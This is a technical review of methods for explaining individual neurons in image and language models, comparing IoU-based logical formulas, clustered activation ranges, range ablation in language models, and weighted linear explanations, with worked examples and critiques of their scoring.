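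A larger concept list also allows many more formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin would ideally test every word in a large vocabulary, such as the 10,000 most common English words, though computer memory prevents this for now. A list of that size allows about 9 × 10^12 formulas of length 3, roughly 740 times as many as 1,105 concepts allow. These counts leave out the choices a user makes when refining the list by hand. The user looks at the images that activate a neuron, thinks of a concept that fits them, and checks whether the IoU rises on the same images. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this is safe because the search discards a concept that fits worse than the existing ones. However, the search still keeps a concept that fits only these particular images.

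The same tool makes this much cheaper to check. A researcher could refine the list on one set of photographs, hold the formula fixed, and then have the model annotate several hundred new photographs of railings or dining rooms instead of paying people to do it. The model may repeat its mistakes there, so someone would still have to check the masks.

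## What changes when the threshold is moved or activations are split into ranges?

A formula depends as much on which activations count as "firing" as on which photographs and labels are used. With the usual setting, the search compares concepts with only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. ResNet-18's 7 × 7 activation maps give each neuron about 1.09 million activations across 22,210 images, and the threshold keeps about 5,400 of them. An activation just below the threshold counts as "off", the same as an activation of zero, so differences among the lower 99.5% don't affect the formula.

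### Lowering the threshold

La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold for 100 neurons in steps, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and searched for a new formula at each step. As the range widened, colours became more common in the formulas and objects less common. They then widened the range from the bottom, starting with activations just above zero. Ranges of equal size at the bottom and top gave different kinds of labels.

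They conclude that neurons recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. They rejected a simpler explanation, that wider ranges favour larger concepts, because colours and objects have similar average areas but moved in opposite directions. That argument is weak if the areas are averages per photograph, because IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset and a typical colour appears in far more photographs than a typical object.

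Suppose that 11 colours divide all the pixels between them, so that an average colour covers about 9% of the dataset, and that an object covers 0.5%. Even with a perfect match, the IoU cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one:

| Share of positions in the range | Highest possible IoU for the colour | Highest possible IoU for the object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.10 |
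| 20% | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.01 |

So the shift from objects to colours would happen even if the neuron responded to the same thing at every level. Comparing the bottom and top ranges gives better evidence, because ranges of equal size put the same limit on every concept.

### One formula for each range

Instead of picking a better threshold, La Rosa and colleagues divide all of a neuron's non-zero activations into ranges and explain each range separately. They call this Clustered Compositional Explanations. It has four steps:

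1. Collect the neuron's activations over the whole probing dataset and discard the zeros.
2. Sort the remaining values into five clusters with K-means. This algorithm assigns each value to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its values, and repeats until the assignments settle.
3. Take the lowest and highest value in each cluster as the limits of a range $[\tau_1, \tau_2]$. For each range, make a mask that is on only where the activation lies between those limits.
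4. Run beam search with the MMESH shortcut on each mask, and return the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

A neuron therefore gets five formulas, one for each range from 1 (the lowest activations) to 5 (the highest). With a single range covering all activations above the usual threshold, the method gives ordinary compositional explanations.

La Rosa and colleagues preferred K-means to a percentile split because percentiles can divide the activations for one concept, such as a car, between two ranges. K-means can also do this, because it groups activations only by size, not by what the photographs show. The researchers acknowledge that the labels depend heavily on where the clustering puts the boundaries.

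They tried 5, 10 and 15 clusters and chose 5. With more clusters, many labels repeated, fewer than about 30% were new, and most scores fell slightly.

### Does the network use the lower activations?

If the network ignored everything below the usual threshold, there would be little reason to explain it. La Rosa and colleagues tested this by masking out one range at a time and counting how often the network changed its prediction:

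| Activations removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

Every range affects the network's predictions, so a description of only the top 0.5% of activations leaves out activity that the network uses. But ResNet-18 averages each activation map before making its prediction, so every non-zero activation contributes, and removing enough of them was bound to change some predictions. The lower ranges also contain far more positions than the top 0.5%, and the highest activations have a much larger effect per position.

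A range may affect predictions without having a describable meaning. Removing range 1 changed almost 10% of predictions, although range 1 had almost no specific labels.

### Measuring more than IoU

Besides IoU, La Rosa and colleagues scored each formula on the three measures described earlier: detection accuracy (the share of the formula's pixels where the neuron fires), sample coverage (the same share counted in photographs) and activation coverage (the share of the firing that the formula covers). "Firing" now means an activation inside the range. They also used explanation coverage and label masking. Explanation coverage is measured over the photographs where the neuron fires, as the share in which the firing overlaps the formula.

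Label masking is the only measure that changes the input. It hides everything outside the formula's regions, runs the network again and compares the new activations with the old ones at the positions in the range. It compares them using cosine similarity, which measures whether two patterns have the same shape, not their scale, so the score would still be 1 if hiding the background halved every activation.

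The averages for ResNet-18, with ADE20K as the probing dataset, were:

| Explanation | IoU | Explanation coverage | Sample coverage | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Label masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label, top 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Three concepts, top 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Average of five ranges | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
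| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Splitting the activations into ranges raises the IoU from 0.08 to 0.15, but most of the increase comes from range 1. The highest range, which contains the activations that earlier methods explain, scores 0.09, hardly more than an ordinary formula.

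### Default labels

Range 1 scores best on five of the six measures. La Rosa and colleagues found this suspicious and looked at the formulas for that range. Many were unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or of colours and something very common, such as "black OR blue OR sky". The same few formulas also appeared for many neurons.

To test whether these neurons really detect colours, the researchers ran the method on untrained networks, whose connection strengths are still random. Every range received a formula of this kind. They therefore call these formulas default labels, which the search returns when the activations reflect no specific concept, and they call a range with such a label unspecialised.

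They then counted unspecialised ranges for 128 random neurons in each of two trained networks:

| Range | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

The networks differ because the ResNet-18 layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest activations are all in range 1. The DenseNet layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative, and those near zero fall in the middle ranges. In both networks, default labels are most common near zero and become rarer further from it.

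In the DenseNet column, Range 1 contains the most negative activations, and 90% of neurons have a fully specific formula there. The usual threshold, which keeps only the highest activations, would miss any concept that a neuron signals by going strongly negative.

A few formulas begin with a default label and end with a specific concept. La Rosa and colleagues call the ranges with these formulas weakly specialised. Such cases make up at most 3% of any range in ResNet-18 but 17% of range 4 in DenseNet. The researchers suspect that K-means has put a boundary in the wrong place and mixed two kinds of activation. The last concept could also match by chance.

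### A label that is true everywhere

Default labels can score well because wide ranges make a high IoU easy to reach. Suppose that a range covers a share $p$ of all positions, a formula covers a share $q$, and the two are unrelated. They then overlap on a share $pq$, which gives

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

A label that is true everywhere has $q = 1$ and an IoU of exactly $p$. Such a label gives no information about the neuron, so a useful formula should at least have an IoU above $p$.

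| Share covered by an unrelated formula | IoU if the range covers 0.5% | IoU if the range covers 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.35 |

This baseline is negligible for the top 0.5% of activations, but when a range covers a third of the dataset, an unrelated formula can score 0.26 by covering half of all pixels. The search can't return a label that is true everywhere, so it joins the largest concepts available, which in Broden are colours.

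The earlier rule for adding an OR clause leads to the same result. At an IoU of 0.27, a clause raises the score if the neuron fires on more than 21% of the pixels the clause adds. If a range covers a third of all positions, the neuron's activation falls in that range on about a third of the pixels of any unrelated concept, which is enough to raise the score. Wide ranges therefore routinely reward adding unrelated concepts that would almost never enter an ordinary formula.

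La Rosa and colleagues do not compare their scores with this baseline. They define the average size of a range as an optional statistic but give no values for it. A later experiment makes it possible to estimate the size of range 1. In their open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the five-range method on all 512 neurons of ResNet-18, with masks from people and from several segmentation models. The photographs and the neurons stayed the same, and these are the results for range 1:

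| Source of masks | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.212 | 0.327 | 0.376 |
| OpenSeed | 0.226 | 0.372 | 0.367 |
| MasQCLIP | 0.112 | 0.137 | 0.373 |

MasQCLIP reserves a "background" label by default, which probably leaves less area for the other labels. Its formulas cover less than half as much of the neuron's firing as the others do, and their IoU is about half as high. Yet detection accuracy stays close to 0.37 in every row. We would expect this if the formulas were unrelated to the neuron, because the neuron would then fire at the same rate inside the area covered by any formula as outside it.

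If so, range 1 covers about 37% of all positions, and a label that is true everywhere would score about 0.37. All four formulas in the table score well below that. By the same reasoning, such a label would score about 0.34 on the 2023 results, above the 0.27 that the formulas reached. So in range 1, which contributes most to the improved average, the formulas do worse than a label that is true everywhere.

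In a network trained on bird species, the score approaches the baseline as the label grows. With OpenSeed masks, the formulas for range 1 covered 93% of the neuron's firing. Their IoU was 0.470, close to their detection accuracy of 0.488.

One way to correct the scores is to measure how far a formula gets from the baseline to a perfect match:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IoU}-p}{1-p}$$

An ordinary three-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.08 on the top 0.5%, scores 0.075. Range 1, with an IoU of 0.27 and a baseline of 0.34, scores −0.11. Range 5's score depends on its size. If it covered 2% of positions, its IoU of 0.09 would give a score of 0.071, slightly below the ordinary formula's. La Rosa and colleagues could settle this by publishing the size of each range.

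The other measures have much the same bias. If a neuron fires over a third of all positions, its firing will overlap with the regions marked by almost any formula in almost any photograph, which raises both explanation coverage and sample coverage. A formula made of common colours covers a large share of the firing whatever the neuron does. It also leaves most of the picture visible in the label-masking test, so the neuron's activations hardly change. Because wide ranges raise nearly all the measures, checking several of them offers little protection, although the near-perfect values did lead La Rosa and colleagues to discover the default labels.

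The open-vocabulary study also shows that agreement between explanations can mislead. Explanations from human and CAT-Seg masks shared 86% and 91% of their labels in the two lowest ranges, but only 56% in the highest. The formulas in the lower ranges agree so often because they depend mainly on which concepts are large. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the remaining differences in those ranges to searches converging on slightly different default labels, such as "building" in one and "person" in the other in the lowest range.

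### From general to specific

Outside the unspecialised ranges, La Rosa and colleagues noticed a pattern in ResNet-18 that they call progressive specialisation. Lower activations tend to match general concepts, such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones match more complex objects. For example, the formulas for neuron 455 involve streets in increasingly specific contexts as the activation rises. The lower activations also tend to lie around the object that produces the highest ones.

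A neuron could well respond weakly to any street and strongly to one kind of street. But enlarging the activation maps could produce part of this pattern on its own. Suppose a neuron detects only windmills, and its 7 × 7 grid has a high value in one cell and zero in all the others. Bilinear interpolation turns this into a smooth hill that covers an area of four cells. Its slopes contain every value between zero and the peak, although the neuron produced none of these intermediate values.

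| Part of the hill, by activation | Share of its area |
|---|---|
| Highest fifth of values | 2% |
| Second highest | 7% |
| Middle | 14% |
| Second lowest | 24% |
| Lowest fifth of values | 52% |

The peak would lie on the windmill and the lower values on the sky around it. The search would then label the highest range "windmill" and a lower one "sky", even though the neuron has only two levels of activity. This could also explain why ranges of equal size got different labels at the lowest and highest activations. The explanation fits neuron 455 less well, because that neuron's formulas all involve streets rather than their surroundings.

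Working on the original 7 × 7 grid, as Harth did, is an easy way to test for the artefact. If progressive specialisation still appeared there, interpolation could not be the cause.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the highest activations alone. One of La Rosa and colleagues' examples is neuron 368, whose formulas for different ranges involve windmills, closets and amusement parks. They describe the remaining 15% or so, which had related concepts in every range, as highly specialised.

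The new test is much harder to pass because the formulas for all five ranges have to be related, so the higher count does not mean that neurons are nearly three times as mixed as people had thought. If each range independently had a 31% chance of looking mixed, only $0.69^5$, or 16%, of neurons would pass in all five. Real ranges are not independent, but the calculation shows how quickly the count of mixed neurons rises with the number of formulas. Boundaries in the wrong place, default labels and slopes around an object can all make a neuron with one trigger look mixed. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgements subjective and the numbers only an indication.

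### Five searches instead of one

Five formulas of three concepts each can put up to 15 concepts in a neuron's description. In the description-length terms used earlier, specifying them takes about 165 bits, compared with about 115 for one formula of ten concepts. Five searches also give five chances to find an accidental match. Each formula is already the best match from its own search, and a reader who picks out the most striking of the five adds another round of selection that favors chance matches.

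On the other hand, each search uses a different part of the neuron's activity. The wider ranges contain many more photographs than the top 0.5%, so a coincidence in one photograph changes the score less. The main danger in the lower ranges is large unrelated concepts, while rare concepts that match by luck are more of a problem in the highest range.

The method's best safeguard is the use of untrained networks, which show what formulas the search returns when the neurons have learned nothing. Neither Mu and Andreas nor Makinwa and colleagues describe using such a control for their formulas. If accidental matches often led to formulas such as "bullring OR pitch", we would expect some of them in untrained networks, but La Rosa and colleagues report only default labels there, even in the highest range. This is evidence that the specific formulas in trained networks are not just products of the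 search.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, k-means sets the ranges separately for each network, so the highest range of an untrained neuron may cover far more of the dataset than that of a trained one. A wide range favours colours, which would hide any tendency to pick up rare concepts. Second, an untrained network's random filters still respond to brightness and colour, so "black OR blue OR grey" might be a fair description of some of its neurons. A closer comparison would use the top 0.5% of activations in both networks, or shuffle the trained neuron's masks between photographs.

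The control also tests only whole formulas, so it can identify "black OR blue OR grey" as a default label but can't show whether the third concept in a specific formula is real. La Rosa and colleagues searched for formulas and scored them on the same photographs, so none of the five formulas has been tested on held-out data. Such a test would use half of the photographs to find the formulas and set the range boundaries, then compare each formula's IoU on the other half with the share of positions there that fall in its range.

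Some of the findings don't depend on the inflated scores. Weak activations in ResNet-18 and activations near zero in DenseNet mostly match no specific concept in the dataset, which supports the usual practice of ignoring them. Ranges 3 and 4 in ResNet-18 almost never receive default labels, so activations in those ranges depend on something in the photographs, even if it is partly the surroundings of an object. The average of 0.15 and the count of 85% should not be taken as evidence that there is more to explain about neurons than their top 0.5% of activations show.

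### Ranges in language models

In language models, researchers have approached the question from the other direction, by starting with a concept and looking for its range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B with texts that people had sorted into classes. One collection, AG News, has four classes of news: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their method, NeuronLens, works as follows:

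1. Record a neuron's activations on all the training texts of one class, and compute their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Assign the range from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$ to that class.
3. Set the neuron to zero whenever its activation falls in this range, and leave it alone otherwise.
4. Measure how much accuracy the model loses on that class and on the other classes.

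They found that the activations for each class roughly follow a bell curve, which means that the range contains almost 99% of them. They then compared zeroing the range with zeroing the neurons altogether, for the 30% of neurons most active for the class in Llama and 50% in the other models. The numbers are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and texts | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, range only |
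|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, zeroing the range is a clearly better way to edit the model than zeroing whole neurons. It removes the target class almost as thoroughly and does less damage to the other classes. It also does less harm to Llama's general abilities. For AG News, zeroing the range raises Llama's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, from 7.0 to 8.0, while zeroing whole neurons raises it to 12.8.

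This is weaker evidence that each concept has its own part of a neuron's activation range. The effect on the target class is almost guaranteed, since the range for that class contains nearly all of its activations. The damage to other classes depends on how far their bell curves are from the target's. If two classes have the same spread and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one contains 93% of the other's activations. Their means have to be 2.5 standard deviations apart before half of the other class's activations fall outside the range.

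Haider and colleagues found that the activations for many pairs of classes overlap, and they acknowledge that ranges cannot completely separate the concepts in a neuron. For Llama and texts labelled by emotion, the overlap was above 75% for 42% of pairs and below 25% for only 4%. For BERT and DBPedia, it was below 25% for 86% of pairs. In GPT-2, the classes overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

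They also read sample texts from different parts of a neuron's activation range. For one Llama neuron, texts near the mean for science and technology were about computer chips, those near the upper limit had more business content, and those near the lower limit included some world news and sport. A language model picked out these themes from ten texts at each point, but it already knew the class labels and which part of the range the texts came from, so a judge without this information would provide better evidence.

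Both methods assume that activation strength helps to separate the things a neuron responds to. But if a neuron fires equally strongly for cats and cars, no boundary between activation values can separate them, and the formula for the highest range will still need an OR. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) also looks beyond the highest activations.

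*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) avoids that problem by keeping only images that activate a neuron strongly and grouping them by content. It crops each image to the region with the highest activation, clusters the crops, then proposes two concepts for each cluster and verifies them. This can separate cats from cars at the same activation level, but it does not explain the weaker activations that the usual threshold discards.

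## Do weighted sums of concepts avoid these problems?

A logical formula is either true or false, so it cannot express that a neuron fires strongly for dogs and weakly for cats. One workaround is to split activations into ranges and use a separate formula for each range. A weighted sum can represent the difference in a single expression by giving each concept a weight.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for dogs, 4 for cats and 0 for anything else. The dataset has 100 photographs, of which 10 show a dog, 10 show a cat and 80 show neither.

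| Description | IoU, threshold at 7 | IoU, threshold at 2 | Correlation with the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| dog OR cat | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10·dog + 4·cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which formula fits better depends on the threshold, and neither formula shows that the response to cats is weaker. The weighted sum gives the exact activations, so it matches the neuron at any threshold.

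The last column gives the correlation between the predictions and the unthresholded activations. "Dog OR cat" scores slightly lower than "dog" here, although it includes both triggers, because it predicts the same activation for cats as for dogs, and cats activate the neuron less. Adding a real but weaker trigger can therefore lower a formula's correlation.

### Fitting the concepts and weights

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, introduced this kind of description at ICML. They had set the neurons of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time. On average, the 2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 10% of its effect on the network's accuracy and error. They therefore wanted a description of the whole range of activations:

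$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j\,P(c_j \mid x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the predicted activation for image $x$, $P(c_j \mid x)$ is the probability that the image contains concept $c_j$, $w_j$ is the concept's weight and $b$ is a constant. The method works as follows:

1. Average the neuron's activation map to get one number per image.
2. Find the probability of every concept in every image. One version uses the dataset's class labels, with broader categories such as "mammal" where available. The other uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, with a list of 8,438 concepts.
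3. Split the images at random into 70% for fitting, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
4. Fit weights for all the concepts at once on the first 70%, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.
5. Take the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights. Try adding each to the concepts already chosen, refit the weights without the penalty, and keep the concept that gives the best correlation on the validation images.
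6. Repeat step 5 until there are ten concepts or no candidate raises the correlation by more than 0.02.

For one ResNet-50 neuron, the version with class labels returned "2.12·lemur + 1.19·beverage + 0.36·mammal + 0.44". A lemur is also a mammal, so the prediction for a lemur is 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92. The prediction is 0.80 for any other mammal, 1.63 for a drink, and 0.44 for a picture with none of these. The weight of "lemur" can therefore only be interpreted together with the weight of "mammal". The weight also depends on where the probabilities come from, since the SigLIP version gave "lemur" a weight of 3.20.

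### Scoring by predicted activation

To score a description, Oikarinen and Weng use it to predict the neuron's activations on the test images. A second SigLIP model estimates which concepts each image contains, because a single model could repeat its own misunderstandings in both the explanation and the test. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\hat{s}(x)\,\hat{a}(x)$$

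The hats show that both sets of values are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Correlation also passed both checks that Oikarinen and colleagues later used to test scoring measures, one that deleted concept labels and one that added them.

The table shows averages for neurons near the end of five networks. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect give each neuron a single label. Oikarinen and Weng did not run Network Dissection on the last three networks.

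| Network and training data | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, class labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP | Concepts per neuron (labels / SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.37 / 4.68 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.70 / 4.25 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 7.60 / 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.97 / 1.82 |
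| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.53 / 1.51 |

The SigLIP version probably benefits from a test that uses a related model. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model for the test instead, the SigLIP version's score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. Its score dropped more than those of the other methods, but it still ranked first.

Even the best weighted sums leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in activations. In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. The score is 1 if the network's error on each image stays the same, and 0 if the predictions are no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The SigLIP sums scored 0.073 for ResNet-50, against 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much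 of the problem lies in the neurons, which may have no simple description.

### Formulas and weighted sums on the same images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, scored both forms on the same 10,000 ImageNet images. To get predicted activations from a formula, they combined the probabilities of its concepts:

- "A AND B" becomes $P(A)\,P(B)$.
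- "A OR B" becomes $1-(1-P(A))(1-P(B))$.
- "NOT A" becomes $1-P(A)$.

For formulas that cover separate activation ranges, they multiplied each result by the midpoint of its range and added them up.

| Description | Concepts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label chosen by IoU | 1 | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Formula chosen by IoU | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Formulas for five ranges | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 |
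| INVERT (chosen by AUC) | 1 | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| INVERT (chosen by AUC) | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Weighted sum, class labels | 1 | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Weighted sum, class labels | 4.37 / 1.97 on average | 0.292 | 0.324 |

The top rows provide some of the evidence on new data that earlier studies of IoU formulas lacked, because the search used Broden and the test used ImageNet. In ResNet-50, three-concept formulas still predicted the neuron better than single labels did, by 0.016. This gain is small but several times the sampling error, so the extra concepts are not all noise. However, it doesn't measure how much of the gain in IoU would remain on new data.

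Going from 3 concepts to 15 by splitting the activations into ranges added only 0.011. In principle, the ranges could work as well as a weighted sum. With one range around 10 for "dog" and another around 4 for "cat", the scoring rule reproduces "10·dog + 4·cat" exactly. In practice, one picture can satisfy the formulas for several ranges, and the rule then adds all their midpoints.

The closest comparison between the two forms is INVERT against the weighted sum with class labels, since both use class labels and broader categories. In ResNet-50, they are about equal with one concept, but further concepts add 0.113 for the weighted sum and 0.047 for INVERT, partly because the weighted sum is longer. INVERT's search probably included the test images, which would have given it an advantage.

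In the ViT, INVERT's score falls as its formulas grow. Overfitting could cause this, but so could the effect in the dog and cat example, where adding a weaker trigger with OR lowered the correlation. The weighted sum was already twice as good as INVERT when both used a single concept, so its lead there comes mostly from choosing a better concept rather than from the weights. The IoU scores for the ViT mean little, because its neurons have no activation map for the method to compare with the masks.

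The comparison also favours weighted sums in two ways. First, their fitting procedure minimises squared error and picks concepts by correlation, which the test also measures, while the formulas were optimised for IoU or AUC. Second, the probability rules for formulas treat concepts as independent. If a model gives "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.6 each, the rule for OR gives 0.84, although the two words mean the same thing. A fairer test would search for the formulas with the highest correlation and compare them with weighted sums of the same length, using the same concepts.

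Oikarinen and colleagues also paid people to mark which images contained a concept. The results broadly agreed with the automatic ranking, but the raters saw only single concepts. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) used a similar correlation score to compare explanations, but also only for single labels. The 2025 scores are therefore the best available evidence for comparing logical formulas with weighted sums, and they favour weighted sums for predicting how active a neuron will be on a whole image.

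### Do the weights cause more overfitting?

A weight can take any value, so a weighted sum can fit chance patterns more easily than a formula with the same concepts. The guarantee that Yan and colleagues derive for neuron explanations doesn't directly apply to weighted sums, because it requires a finite list of candidates. Rounding each weight to one of 100 values would make the list finite. With 22,210 images and ten concepts chosen from 1,105, the earlier ceiling on how far a search can understate a description's error would then be 0.048, compared with 0.043 for formulas. By this rough measure, the weights add little risk of overfitting.

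The stopping rule reduces the risk far more. Beam search for formulas accepts any gain in IoU on the images it searched. Oikarinen and Weng require the correlation to rise by 0.02 on images that they did not use to fit the weights. With 5,000 validation images, as for ImageNet, an unrelated concept would typically change the correlation by about 0.001 or less, so few accidental matches should pass.

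The same rule also discards real triggers if they are rare. Suppose the correlation is already 0.30 and a new concept appears in one image out of a thousand, as a single ImageNet class does. Adding it would raise the correlation by 0.02 only if the neuron's activation were about 3.5 standard deviations higher on those images. A short weighted sum is therefore not evidence that the neuron has few triggers.

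A longer list of concepts doesn't always help on unseen images either. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced their 8,438 concepts with the 20,000 most common English words, the average score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.356. They suggest that the longer list was noisier and lacked some precise class names.

None of this helps with concepts that are missing from the list, such as vertical rails. Separate weights for cradles, buses and fire escapes would still fit the test images, just as an OR of the three would.

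### What a weighted sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, each concept adds the same amount whatever else is in the picture. It therefore cannot describe a neuron that fires for water unless the water is blue:

| Photograph | Neuron | water − blue | water − (water AND blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lake | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue lake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue car | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Red car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

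Canceling the response to a blue lake requires a weight of −1 on "blue", which also lowers the prediction for a blue car. No other choice of weights gets all four right. "Table AND dining room" has the same problem, because the neuron responds only when both are present.

Adding a combined term such as "water AND blue" solves the problem, as the last column shows. But 1,105 concepts form 609,960 pairs, so allowing every pair would bring back much of the large search that formulas require. Replacing negative predictions with zero would also correct the prediction for the blue car. Oikarinen and Weng's method does neither, and its search starts with the highest weights, so it will rarely consider concepts with negative weights.

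La Rosa and Gilpin defend formulas partly because they can describe such exclusions, which they call "encoded absence". A reader can also check a formula one clause at a time, for example with the green and blue lakes suggested earlier. A weighted sum also makes testable predictions. But when its concepts overlap, as "lemur" and "mammal" do, a single weight doesn't give the whole effect of adding a concept to a picture.

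Formulas also show where in the image a neuron responds. For neuron 56 of ResNet-18, the best formula picks out tables and chairs in dining rooms, and readers can lay its mask over the neuron's activation map. CLIP-Dissect, which uses one number per image, labels the same neuron as an indoor scene at an inn. That label may predict which photographs activate the neuron, but it does not show that the neuron responds to the furniture.

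Information about location may also make labels more stable. Yan and colleagues randomly resampled the probing images 100 times and searched for each neuron's label again each time. They found that Network Dissection, which compares locations, gave more consistent labels than CLIP-Dissect, and suggest that location is the reason. They compared only single labels, so the result doesn't show whether long formulas are stable.

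In their open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin describe correlation-based methods as complementary to formulas, and say there is no established way to compare the two. The 2025 scores allow a comparison, but they reduce each activation map to one number, which removes the information about location. Oikarinen and Weng note that their method could instead use a probability for each concept at each pixel, though this would take more computation. Researchers could then test both kinds of explanation on where a neuron fires as well as how strongly.
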